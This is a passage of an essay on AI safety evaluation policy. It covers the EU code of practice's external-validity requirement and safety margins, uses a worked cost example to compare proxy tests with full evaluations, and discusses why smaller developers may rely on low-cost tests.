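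The code also calls for rigorous evaluations to have *external validity*. The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines this as calibration good enough for the results to serve as a proxy for a model's behaviour outside the test. Its examples of evidence are records of the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. These mostly concern content validity. A record of past forecasts and results would be more direct evidence of calibration, and the glossary's open-ended list of examples allows it.

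Other parts of the code are closer to the routine above. Developers must set safety margins that account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which they can't know without keeping such a record. They must also update their reports if something materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations, or if a model gains new tools or much more computing power for its answers. The code lets developers decide how large an error counts as undermining validity, so a rule set in advance would be useful here too.

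### The cost of checking

Even with these full evaluations, using a proxy can cost much less than fully evaluating every version. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of its models in a year, and the proxy costs 1 unit per version while a full evaluation costs 100. Fully evaluating all 50 would cost 5,000 units. Running the proxy on all 50 and the full evaluation on the 10 that reach the trigger would cost 1,050. Adding full evaluations of five versions that scored below the trigger would raise the total to 1,550, which is 69% less than fully evaluating every version.

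Most of the saving would disappear if the proxy's errors grew. If they required a larger safety margin, and 40 of the 50 versions then reached the trigger, the total with the five extra checks would be 4,550, only 9% less than evaluating everything. The developer would then do better to drop the proxy for this purpose.

Time can be a greater obstacle than money. The EU code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most kinds of risk, so a developer could hardly run a full evaluation on every saved version of a model in training. This is a good reason to run short tests between full evaluations, but a weaker reason to skip the full evaluation before a major release, when the possible harm may justify a four-week delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of development and use, and acknowledges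 that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases.

Smaller developers have a stronger case for relying on low-cost tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not among the most advanced, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. The risk of missing a dangerous capability is probably lower for these companies, because others have already evaluated stronger models and a weaker one is likely to be well below the danger level. This reasoning is less reliable if the company's model has an unusual design or specialises in a dangerous field.
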